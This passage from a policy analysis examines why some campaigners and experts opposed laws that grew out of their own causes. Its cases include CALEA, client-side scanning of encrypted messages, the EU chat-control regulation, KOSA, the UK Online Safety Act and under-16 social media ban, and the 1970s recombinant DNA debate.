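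EFF's board decided that October to stop taking part in Washington politics. In December Berman and two other senior officials resigned and formed CDT. According to Garfinkel, Berman was telling friends that EFF had got cold feet. So CDT was founded by the people who had negotiated CALEA, and was not a protest against the law.

CALEA is a poor example of a cause's founders rejecting the law it produced, because the FBI first pushed for wiretap access and EFF opposed the idea from the start. But some of its safeguards came from EFF and CDT, which spent years defending them against the agency that applied the act.

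In 1999 CDT and a wireless trade association challenged a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule requiring companies to be able to locate mobile phones, but the court let it stand (CDT 2009). In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. EFF's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)* argues that this ignored the act's plain language, and EFF and its allies sued. In June 2006 a federal appeals court called the FCC's reading a reasonable policy choice. The 2005 extension was an example of bureaucratic drift, because the FCC moved a limit that EFF had negotiated with legislators eleven years earlier.

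The critics also turned out to be right about security. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies' wiretap systems. EPIC's *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) reports that EPIC, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union had objected in 1997 to building those systems before the industry had settled its security procedures.

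### The Princeton researchers who warned against their own design

Kulshrestha and Mayer took the case for detection seriously. In October 2019 the US attorney general and officials from the US, Britain and Australia asked Facebook to pause its plans for end-to-end encryption, citing child abuse. Mayer (2019) responded within days with *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, which examined what a service could do without reading everyone's messages. He and Kulshrestha, a graduate student, then spent about two years building an experimental system.

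The simplest designs put the list of hashes on the phone, which is suitable only if it doesn't matter that offenders can study the list. In the more elaborate designs, the phone and server compare hashes without revealing the list to the user or telling the user about a match. The paper describes the designs as practical for phones. That was optimistic for the private ones, since checking one picture against a million entries took about 27 seconds, and the method missed almost 17 percent of slightly altered images.

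In an August 2021 Washington Post op-ed, the researchers raised a problem that better engineering would not fix. The system could match any images on its list, so a government could order a service to add hashes of protest posters, and users would have no way to notice. Keeping the list secret stops offenders from learning how to avoid detection, but it also hides misuse. They also mentioned false matches and the risk of malicious users framing innocent people. Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, notes that the two had reached their conclusion before Apple announced a nearly identical system.

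They never said the problem of abuse images was exaggerated. A passage that Mind Matters (2021) reprinted describes them as "horrified" by the spread of such material on encrypted platforms. In an interview with NPR (2021), Mayer said they had solved the hard technical problem of matching.

Apple replied to such criticism by promising to refuse government demands to scan for other content and to use only hashes that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied. The two-country rule is a partial safeguard, but the promise to refuse demands depends on Apple's willingness to defy governments in countries where it sells phones. The Washington Post's editorial board disagreed with Kulshrestha and Mayer and thought Apple's tool involved trade-offs like any other. Two technical directors from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued for detection in *Thoughts on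 Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), writing that they had found no reason why scanning on the device could not be safe in many situations.

Apple stopped developing its tool for finding child abuse images in December 2022, The Verge reported. Two years later, a woman whose childhood abuse images still circulate sued the company on behalf of thousands of victims. She complained that Apple had announced a way to find such images and then failed to use it. Kulshrestha and Mayer's argument does not include another way to find them.

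The Princeton case is weak evidence about laws. Kulshrestha and Mayer developed a technique but had not proposed a law requiring its use. No legislature had adopted their system, and they were criticizing a company's plan. They also asked for more research on the dangers rather than a ban. Within a year, however, the European Commission had proposed a law that would have made a technique of this kind compulsory.

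### The Kinderschutzbund and the EU regulation

The Commission published its proposal in May 2022. It required online services to assess and reduce the risk that offenders would use them. If a significant risk remained, the authorities could, after a legal procedure, issue a detection order requiring the company to scan its customers' communications for weeks or months. According to Tuchtfeld (2022), a suspicious message would go to a new EU Centre and then, if the suspicion held up, to Europol or national police. The proposal also covered Signal, Threema and WhatsApp, even though they cannot see what their users send.

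In a statement for a Bundestag hearing on 1 March 2023, the Kinderschutzbund (2023) strongly welcomed the proposal's aim and said that many of the measures matched its own concerns. It supported risk assessments and the EU Centre, provided the centre was independent of Europol. It also went further than many privacy campaigners would, calling for platforms and file hosts to be required to scan their servers for abuse images and to use AI to look for new ones.

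The association rejected the detection order. It argues that children need confidential communication to ask for help, especially if they face discrimination. It predicts that scanning would turn more teenagers into suspects, because many send sexual pictures of themselves, and that false reports would slow down investigators. It also objects that an order would punish the wrong people. If a bank ignored the rules on money laundering, the association says, nobody would respond by monitoring all its customers' accounts.

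The association's position has a weak point. In the same statement, the association notes that groomers often meet children on games or social networks and then try to move them to more private channels such as WhatsApp. Scanning on servers would miss whatever happens after that move. The association proposes more police officers online, easier reporting for children and better moderation where the contact starts. These measures may well be a better use of money, but they don't detect anything in the private chat.

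In April 2024 European police chiefs jointly warned that end-to-end encryption would stop companies from seeing abuse on their services and reporting it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, also favours detection, though it says no single tool is perfect. Its *Separating fact from fiction* compares detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes matter less when the slices are stacked. This is a good reply to the complaint that scanning misses things, but a weaker one on false matches, since each extra tool adds its own errors unless a person or a second tool must confirm each match.

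Police and abuse survivors are divided over these laws. The head of the BDK, the German detectives' union, expects scanning to produce many more reports with no criminal relevance, on top of the large number of reports platforms already send. Alexander Hanff, an abuse survivor and privacy campaigner, has argued since 2020 that victims need confidential channels.

Of the three cases, the Kinderschutzbund's is closest to CCRI's. It had asked for parts of the law and kept supporting them, but opposed a provision that widened the law beyond what it wanted. It is less certain that the Kinderschutzbund was an originating advocate, because its statement shows that it shared many of the Commission's aims, which is weaker evidence than a dated model statute. A coalition of child rights advocates that Eurochild quoted in December 2025 wanted a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every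 form of abuse, including grooming.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

The EU has moved a long way toward the Kinderschutzbund's position on encryption. In April 2023, weeks after the hearing, the German government came out against measures that would weaken end-to-end encryption, according to a Bundestag paper. The association was one critic among many, so the timing is little evidence of its influence. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) collects reports that the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped compulsory scanning by November 2025. Opponents said the new text would still press companies to scan "voluntarily".

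*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that in the negotiations the Council wanted services to be free to scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of suspects. The two sides have provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). France's representative called this a concession to Parliament. In July the EU adopted an interim law that lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

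A negotiating session on 29 September ended without a deal on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, credited public pressure and Parliament's firmness with preventing a "dirty deal" (Breyer, 2026, *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*). According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would accept scanning only for known images, with advance approval and specific targets. The next session is on 8 December. If the Council's version prevails, the Kinderschutzbund will have kept scanning out of encrypted messages but lost the compulsory server scanning it had asked for.

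Britain has gone furthest in giving itself powers to reach into encrypted messages. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. The children's charity NSPCC, a leading campaigner for the act, wanted it to cover private messaging, while Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was technically feasible, but Parliament left the clause in. Ofcom consulted on accuracy standards for the technology, and by the end of 2025 it had not ordered anyone to scan encrypted messages.

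A separate British power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to keep data accessible to the authorities. Neither power requires another act of Parliament. After press reports of such an order in February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order covering only British users' data.

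In the United States, Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal introduced the EARN IT Act in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The bills would have removed platforms' Section 230 protection from claims over child abuse material, so that states and victims could sue. Under the later versions, offering encryption could not by itself make a company liable, but courts could consider it as evidence, so a company might decide it was safest to stop encrypting. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill each time, but the full Senate never voted on it. NCMEC and NCOSE supported it, while EFF and CDT opposed it throughout.

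### Rival causes more than disappointed founders

The dispute over EARN IT is typical in that the organizations that had asked for detection kept asking for it, and those that opposed it had been defending private communication since before the bills existed. It helps to check whether an opponent would have supported the bill without the clause on private messages. In its 1994 statement, EFF objected to the whole concept of a wiretap mandate, so narrowing CALEA only made it tolerable. The Kinderschutzbund would have supported the EU regulation without that clause, and it wanted stricter rules for platforms' servers.

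The conflict over encryption policy is therefore mainly between two causes, child protection and privacy, though at least one child-protection body opposed part of a law it otherwise wanted. Because both causes try to protect some of the same people, a child-protection group can raise the same objection as EFF without changing sides.

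## Why do some child safety campaigners oppose online child safety laws?

Child protection groups mostly opposed privacy groups in the dispute over encrypted messages, but laws on social media have split the child protection groups themselves. Much of the disagreement is about the duty of care that bereaved parents in the United States and Britain wanted legislators to place on platforms. The US House of Representatives removed that duty from its bill. The British Parliament passed an act, but some of the people who had campaigned for one say it isn't working. In 2026 the British government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, though many of the same campaigners had asked it not to.

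### The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. According to CT Mirror (2026), the current Senate version would require social media, gaming, messaging and streaming services to let children and parents turn off features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Its main provision would require companies to "exercise reasonable care" in designing their products, so as to reduce a list of harms to young users such as sexual or physical abuse, substance use disorders and some mental illnesses.

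The most persistent campaigners for that provision have been ParentsSOS, a coalition of about 20 families who lost children to online harms, and Fairplay, a nonprofit that opposes marketing to children and helped found the coalition. Maurine Molak, a co-founder of ParentsSOS, lost her 16-year-old son David to suicide after he was bullied online. She has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to talk to members of Congress about the bill.

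Molak says the families had been meeting legislators for about three years by late 2025, so they joined around the time the senators introduced the bill, or a little later. They were therefore founders of the campaign more than authors of its text. But Molak says they asked for a duty of care "in every meeting", so any drift can be measured against that request.

The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. The House never voted on it, and Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted to be sure that a duty of care would not lead to violations of free speech. In November 2025, House members introduced their own version, which removed the duty and added a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own child safety laws. Fairplay's *Survivor Parents 'Deeply Disappointed' in House Version* (2025) lists laws in Maryland, Nebraska, Texas and New York that the clause could have nullified.

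The House draft was weaker than what the families had asked for, and it would override state laws that some of them had spent years getting passed. NCOSE, which had supported the Senate bill, took the same view in *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections & Adds Preemption Clause*.

The House text changed again before the vote. The comparison below draws on the Fairplay statement, Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), and Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan smorgasbord of children's online safety legislation passes the House*.

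| | Earlier House text | Text the House passed in June 2026 | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | No duty of care | "Reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a short list of harms | Reasonable care in designing the product, for a longer list of harms |
| When a platform must treat a user as a child | It actually knows, or willfully ignores the signs | It knows or should have known | Objective circumstances fairly imply it |
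| State laws | Federal law displaces them | States may pass stronger ones | States may pass stronger ones |

Suppose a 14-year-old watches two videos about dieting, and over the next month the recommendation software fills her feed with more extreme ones until she stops eating. Under the Senate bill, an enforcer could ask what the company knew about this pattern, whether it had tested for it, and whether a reasonable designer would have acted. Those questions wouldn't arise under the House text, because eating disorders aren't on its list of harms, which Roll Call gives as threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling, and financial harm from deceptive practices. The girl would still benefit from default settings that limit features meant to keep her watching, but the company would have no general responsibility for what the software did to her.

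Opponents of the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) argue that a company that fears a lawsuit over dieting videos can protect itself most cheaply by hiding everything on the subject, including advice on recovering from an eating disorder. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Record, in *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, that KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship". John Perrino of the Internet Society, who takes no position on the bill, asked who would decide what counts as reasonable, since the answer could change with each administration.

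Blumenthal answers that the duty concerns design and is neutral about content. That works well for features such as midnight notifications and endless feeds, which a regulator can judge without looking at what anyone posted. It works less well for recommendations, since a feed of dieting videos is dangerous only because of what the videos show. Many of the parents also want the recommendation software regulated more than anything else.

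### What the parents' opposition changed

After rejecting the House draft, the families kept negotiating over it. In June 2026 Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, agreed on a package called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which included a version of KOSA. The deal changed the preemption clause so that states could go further than the federal rules. It also made it easier to show that a platform knew it was dealing with a child. Josh Golin, Fairplay's director, says that the old standard let companies collect data from children under 13 who claimed to be older.

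The provision that bereaved parents had attacked by name in November was gone seven months later. The Record reported that the parents played a pivotal role in the talks, though they were not the only cause, since Pallone also wanted states to keep their powers. Their objections achieved more than CCRI's objections to the Take It Down Act.

House leaders brought the package up under suspension of the rules, so nobody could offer an amendment restoring the duty of care. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), it passed on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, clearing the required two-thirds by 11 votes.

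The bill's first critics then disagreed about it, and parents who had lost children were readier to accept a partial law than the senators who had written a stronger one. In Fairplay's *KIDS Act Statement* (2026), ten parents from seven ParentsSOS families thanked Guthrie and Pallone, called the agreement an important step, and said they still wanted a duty of care. Fifteen children's and medical groups also wrote in support. In a statement on the same day as Fairplay's, the Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), called the House text "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Blumenthal had already urged the House not to vote on it.

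Passing a duty of care may also require concessions unrelated to children. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA, federal age verification, and a bill on digital replicas of people's voices and faces. Blackburn had been working with the White House on the package. The families objected to losing state laws on child safety. Under such a deal, other people would lose other laws, and the families would have to decide whether that was their concern.

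In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill on a unanimous voice vote. The bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Blackburn told the hearing that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. On 1 October Hagen (2026), in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*, found advocates still pressing for passage. As of December 2026, only the short session between the midterm elections and early January remains. If the chambers don't pass one text by then, both bills lapse and the sponsors have to start again in the new Congress. Golin notes that the two versions are closer than they were a year ago. The remaining gap is the duty of care, the provision the families cared about most.

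### The Meta settlement

While Congress argued, 52 state and territorial attorneys general took Meta to court, accusing it of deliberately hooking children on Facebook and Instagram and hiding the risks. Four days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion. The Law360 article *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (2026) reports that the company must also set default daily time limits, block notifications at night, interrupt endless scrolling, check ages and strengthen parental controls. About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether several competitors adopt similar measures.

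Much of that list resembles KOSA's safeguards. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer who specializes in children's privacy, told Law360 that state child safety laws seem to have been "a starting place" for the settlement's terms. If she is right, the settlement supports the parents' opposition to preemption, because the House draft of November 2025 would have displaced many of those laws.

The settlement supports the duty of care less clearly, since opponents can point out that the states won a great deal without one. But it binds only one company and came years after the harm, and technology trade groups are still challenging many of the state laws as First Amendment violations.

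### The Online Safety Act and its disappointed supporters

In Britain, Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed the duty of care from 2018 for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. They borrowed the idea from the law on safety at work. A platform would have one general duty to look for risks and reduce them, and a regulator would check whether its steps were working. Parliament would not have to list every bad kind of post, just as it doesn't list every dangerous machine. The government adopted much of this in a 2019 policy paper.

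The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, after four years of redrafting. It contains separate duties on illegal content, content harmful to children and other subjects, rather than one general duty. Ministers dropped the duties on legal material that might harm adults after critics said these duties would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Other changes favoured the campaigners. Parliament made senior managers criminally liable for some failures, and it gave coroners a way to obtain a platform's data about a child who had died, which bereaved families had asked for.

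Ofcom writes codes that list measures for each duty, and the act treats a company that adopts those measures as having complied. If a platform's own risk assessment finds that disappearing messages help adults to groom children, but the code has no measure for such messages, the platform can follow the code, leave the feature unchanged, and still be within the law. Under Woods and Perrin's design, the platform would have had to act on the finding.

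A fair defense of the codes is that companies can know in advance what will satisfy Ofcom, and Ofcom doesn't have to argue in court each time about what was reasonable. In Britain, the codes therefore address Perrino's worry about KOSA, that nobody knows who decides what "reasonable" means. But they also leave companies little reason to do anything the codes don't list.

Ian Russell has been the act's best-known supporter and one of its best-known critics. His daughter Molly took her own life in 2017, at 14. The foundation her family set up in her memory says Instagram's software recommended more than 2,000 pieces of harmful content to her in her last months. In January 2025, before the act's main duties took effect, Russell told the prime minister that the country was going backwards on online safety. The foundation complained that the first codes from Ofcom, the regulator, had no specific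 measure for social media companies on suicide and self-harm material, and later that Ofcom was slow to act against a suicide forum.

Molly Rose Foundation's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a response to a government consultation, calls the act "a crucial part of the solution" but says that, as drafted, it is not working as intended. The foundation wants quick legislation to remove barriers to enforcement, followed by a new act with a "systemic Duty of Care" under which Ofcom would judge companies by outcomes and conduct. It reminds Labour that in January 2023, when the party was in opposition, Lucy Powell said she had met many of the bereaved families and had told them Labour would act.

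The foundation's evidence is serious, but it doesn't quite show that the act has failed, because both pieces of research were done before Ofcom's codes on protecting children took effect in July 2025. The foundation's researchers opened accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl and engaged briefly with popular posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. After that, 96 percent of the videos that TikTok recommended and 97 percent of those on Instagram Reels were potentially harmful. That category is broad, and on Reels 8 percent of the recommended videos promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm. In a separate survey of 1,897 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 37 percent said that in the previous week they had come across posts about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders of a kind that the act probably covers. Only a repeat of the same tests would show whether the codes have fixed the problem.

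Russell's opposition is partial, and it is the clearest case of weakening in this field. He wants Parliament to keep the act but bring it closer to the design that its first proponents published.

### Charities against a ban for under-16s

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the first by any country, took effect in December 2025. Platforms must keep these children off even if their parents would allow it. The Molly Rose Foundation objected while the bill was before the Australian parliament. The Independent's *Australian social media ban for under-16s a 'retrograde step', UK charity says* quotes the charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, warning of a "cliff edge of harm" when children turn 16.

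In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to ban social media for under-16s, and more than 60 Labour MPs supported a ban, according to Full Fact's *Banning social media for under-16s could create more problems than it solves* (2026). The same month, 42 charities, experts and bereaved families signed the Molly Rose Foundation's *Joint statement from children's and online safety organisations, experts and bereaved families* (2026), which called bans "the wrong solution". The signatories included the NSPCC, 5Rights, Childnet and the Internet Watch Foundation.

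These campaigners argue that a ban would lead some children to move to smaller services with weaker protections, while their parents thought they were safe. At 16, children would join unreformed platforms with no experience of using them. Gay and autistic teenagers would lose places where they find friends and advice, and all children would lose one route to helplines such as Childline. The Molly Rose Foundation added in its consultation response that a child who is breaking a ban may be less willing to tell an adult when something goes wrong.

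As an alternative, the signatories wanted companies to properly enforce the existing minimum age of 13. For older children, platforms would have to switch off features that are risky at a given age, much as films have age ratings. The foundation wanted to ban personalized recommendations for under-16s unless companies passed a series of tests.

Campaigners for a ban reply, with good reason, that one family can't solve the problem alone. A child without an account is left out when all her friends have one, so parents give in, and each new account makes it harder for the next parent to refuse. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, popularized this argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). A law would set the same rule for every family at once. Parentkind's *Social Media Ban Joint Letter* (2026), backed by 26 public figures and campaigners from 13 organizations, asked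 the three main party leaders to support the amendment in the Lords. Bereaved parents have also campaigned for a ban, including Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered by two teenagers in 2023.

The ban's supporters can also argue that the charities' approach had been tried. Fiona Spargo-Mabbs, who founded a drug education charity after her son's death, responded to the government's announcement by saying that years of constructive work with technology companies, and then the Online Safety Act, had failed to protect young people (DSM Foundation, 2026). Someone who shares the Molly Rose Foundation's view of the act might reasonably doubt that a better-drafted version would protect them.

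NSPCC somewhat softened its opposition to a ban. Its chief executive, Chris Sherwood, had written that a ban would punish teenagers for the platforms' failures. Soon afterwards, as NSPCC's *Government must stand up to big tech* reports, he set out three measures he preferred but said that if ministers did nothing, a ban would be "better than nothing". In May, NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation signed a letter with Smartphone Free Childhood, a parents' movement, although the signatories disagreed about banning accounts. The letter asked the government to stop platforms from offering under-16s infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and streaks, according to Manx Radio's *Social media firms need to prove platforms are safe*.

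The government announced the ban on 15 June. Russell told the BBC that he was "quite frankly, dismayed", and his foundation accused the prime minister of taking "the politically expedient option". Coram, a children's charity, welcomed the announcement and asked how anyone would enforce it.

Detailed plans followed on 7 December. According to *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026), the ban will start on 26 May 2027, and the government expects it to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and several others. Ofcom will be able to fine companies that break the rules £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

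A site falls under the ban if users can see other people's posts and it has an infinite feed or other "persuasive features", such as likes or recommendation algorithms. A platform that removes those features escapes the ban. This is much closer to the charities' plan than a simple age limit, because it gives companies a reason to offer a version without the features the charities wanted to restrict. Ministers also plan rules to stop under-16s from live-streaming or talking to strangers on any service. The campaigners didn't prevent the ban, but they got part of what they wanted. It isn't clear from the plans whose arguments persuaded ministers.

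The Liberal Democrats see the same details as loopholes, because platforms could recategorize themselves and children could still scroll without an account. The government says it will stop platforms from offering infinite feeds to people who aren't logged in.

### The first evidence from Australia

The charities relied heavily on *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed Australian teenagers four months after the ban took effect. About one in four of the 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. The teenagers said they would comply only if roughly two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular.

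The researchers conclude that compliance has a tipping point. Suppose every pupil in a class of 30 will stay off social media only if about 20 classmates do. If seven are off at the start of term, they would go back, because most of the class is still online. If 25 are off, they would stay off. A ban can therefore settle at almost full compliance or almost none, depending on how many pupils comply at first. Real teenagers have different thresholds, so a few will stay off whatever the others do.

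A second survey two months later fits this account. Bursztyn and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), that adherence had fallen to about 5 percent, which would be one or two pupils in that class.

These results are bad for the ban, but they have limits. The teenagers reported their own behavior, and their thresholds are answers to a hypothetical question. A June policy brief gives the sample size as roughly 2,000 teenagers, while *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*, by the paper's co-author Sunstein, gives it as 835. The survey measured whether teenagers obeyed the ban, so a teenager who still has an account but uses it half as much would count as a failure. Most importantly, 14- and 15-year-olds already had accounts and friends on the platforms when the ban arrived. Children who were 10 at the time may face quite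 different pressures at 14, and nobody can survey them at that age until about 2029.

The study also gives the ban's supporters an argument. Like Haidt, it argues that a teenager's choice depends on what other teenagers do, and it adds numbers. Sunstein has written about goods that people pay for but wish did not exist. A reader who sees social media this way could conclude that Australia should enforce its ban more strictly, so that compliance passes the tipping point. The study recommends adding measures that act on social norms and on the incentives of platforms and users.

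The Molly Rose Foundation holds a ban and its own proposals to different standards. It calls a ban irresponsible unless the government is fully confident it can introduce it effectively and enforce it rigorously. It says of its own proposals that uncertainty about how platform design causes harm "should not be a barrier to action". The research is uncertain for both. The foundation cites a review for the British government that found a small correlation between time on social media and poor mental health but could not establish a cause. There is still a case for treating them differently, because switching off autoplay does a teenager very little harm even if it turns out to be useless, while a ban that makes them lose touch with friends does more.

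### Too weak, or too blunt

Campaigners complain that legislators asked less of companies in KOSA and the Online Safety Act than the campaigners had proposed. The complaint about the under-16 ban is harder to classify. The ban is wider than the charities' plan because it shuts out every child under 16, whatever the risk to that child. But it may also be weaker, because a company that only has to keep younger children off has less reason to redesign the service they will join at 16. The Online Safety Act's child safety duties still cover 16- and 17-year-olds, though, and the government plans overnight curfews and autoplay off by default for that age group, who could change these settings.

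It also isn't clear that the ban is a case of drift, since the charities never proposed it and other campaigners did. Parentkind can say that the government listened and acted, with little drift. Russell can say that he spent years persuading the country that social media was harming children, and that the government used that concern to justify a remedy he thinks is wrong. Both accounts are accurate. The case fits the pattern only for groups that had proposed a different remedy for the same harm and saw the government set it aside, which is well documented for the Molly Rose Foundation.

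Campaigners who find a law too weak also use different tactics from those who find it too blunt. ParentsSOS could accept the House bill as a step and keep asking for more, since its later text did not stop states from imposing a duty of care. Russell could not so easily treat the ban as a first step toward his plan, because he thought the ban itself would do harm.

### Age checks and the critics who never supported these laws

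Every law in this section depends on platforms knowing which users are children, so they have to check adults too. A platform can ask for an identity document and match it to a selfie, estimate age from the face alone, or infer it from the account, since anyone who opened an account in 2009 is over 16 by now. Estimates from faces are often wrong by a year or more, so a platform that has to keep out 15-year-olds will either let some through or ask many 17- and 18-year-olds for documents.

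Civil liberties groups have objected to these laws since they first appeared. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, said on the day of the announcement that the government was "imposing digital ID checkpoints for the internet" (Big Brother Watch (2026)). In the United States, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the Kids Online Safety Act would push platforms toward verifying everyone's age, and they want Congress to pass privacy laws instead.

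Civil liberties groups share some conclusions with the disappointed campaigners, and news coverage can easily confuse the two, but their objections to the House bill differed. The House removed the duty of care, which CDT had called an incentive for censorship. Joe Mullin of EFF still attacked the new package for its age checks, its rules on speech and its provisions on private messages, in an article that Techdirt published three days before the vote. Fairplay had wanted the same bill to be tougher. Some LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition to the Senate bill after its authors narrowed it, because they had a specific fear about young people losing access to support that an amendment could address.

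The 42 signatories of the British joint statement opposed the ban, as Big Brother Watch did, but they also called for "highly effective age assurance" to keep younger children off social media.

The parents' success in changing the knowledge standard is likely to widen this gap. KOSA expressly does not require companies to verify ages, but once a company is liable for what it should have known about a user's age, its safest course is to check everyone. Golin counts the new standard among the campaign's main gains, while EFF considers it another reason to reject the bill.

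## Has the same thing happened outside internet policy?

Older American disputes over gene splicing, atomic energy, prison sentences and the climate suggest that the pattern extends beyond communications technology, the subject of all the campaigns described so far. In each dispute, people known for raising an alarm opposed the leading bill that responded to it. The pattern may therefore not depend on something specific to communications technology, such as legislators who barely know the products. However, none of these opponents had written the bill they fought, and many of the biologists in the gene-splicing dispute had stopped believing in the danger.

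### The biologists who paused their own research

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to genes from a bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned him, fearing that the virus's genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that Berg then consulted other scientists. Berg put the work off because he could not be sure it was safe for his own staff.

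By 1973 other researchers could put recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) into bacteria that copied it. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had made the technique work. Many scientists protested, but the pause held worldwide, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

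In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California. Most of them agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976.

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment two kinds of protection. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, researchers had to use a strain in which only one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive there. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH grants, but a drug company using its own money had no such reason to comply.

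That gap was one reason Congress considered bills in 1977, and local politics was another. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended such work for seven months and appointed a board of residents with no professional interest in the research to study it. The board let the work proceed under rules stricter than NIH's, and the city adopted those rules as an ordinance.

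Senator Edward Kennedy's bill went much further than the 1974 signatories had requested. It would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six of the commissioners would have had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research, Sullivan notes in *Legislating the Laboratories*, a summer 1977 New York Times article. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* gives the penalty as up to $10,000 per day for each violation. Towns could also set stricter rules. A rival House bill left the rules to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare and much of the enforcement to local committees.

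Scientists organized against the Senate bill. At two of that summer's Gordon Research Conferences, annual meetings of specialists, 277 participants signed protests. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist who led a coalition of scientific societies, objected to the cost of a new bureaucracy and to the power it gave people outside the field. But he told the Chronicle of Higher Education that the House bill met most of the coalition's principles (Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*).

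Some universities even wanted a federal law, provided it overrode local ones. *Red Tape and DNA*, by Chira, reports that Harvard lobbied hard for that clause and withdrew its support from the House bill when an amendment weakened it. Harvard wanted the clause because a city council had just delayed it for seven months, whereas the bereaved parents who campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act fought to keep federal law from overriding the good state laws they had won.

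### How much of the biologists' reversal was drift?

Berg's opposition to legislation grew in stages. Early in 1977 he attacked the proposed licences, fines and prison terms, but still wanted companies to follow the NIH guidelines and suggested that a law or executive order could put a government department in charge of that. In September Berg (1977) sent Daniel Nathans, another of the 1974 signatories, four drafts of a joint public letter on the legislation. He also hoped to persuade a National Academy of Sciences committee to oppose any law, in which case the matter "might die". In January 1979 Berg (1979) wrote to Senator Harrison Schmitt that he was "unalterably and unequivocally" against legislation at any level of government.

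His first position was a response to drift. He had proposed a pause and a meeting of experts, and Congress had answered with licences and inspectors. This was widening, because the rules would reach more people with more force. His 1979 position had a different cause. He told Schmitt that four years of data and experience had removed his early worries, and that society had more to fear from government intrusion in research than from the research itself. Someone who believes that would oppose even a perfectly drafted law.

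The evidence had changed a good deal by then. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had bred a strain of *E. coli* that could multiply only under special laboratory conditions. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that researchers could not make the standard laboratory strain cause an epidemic by inserting DNA into it.

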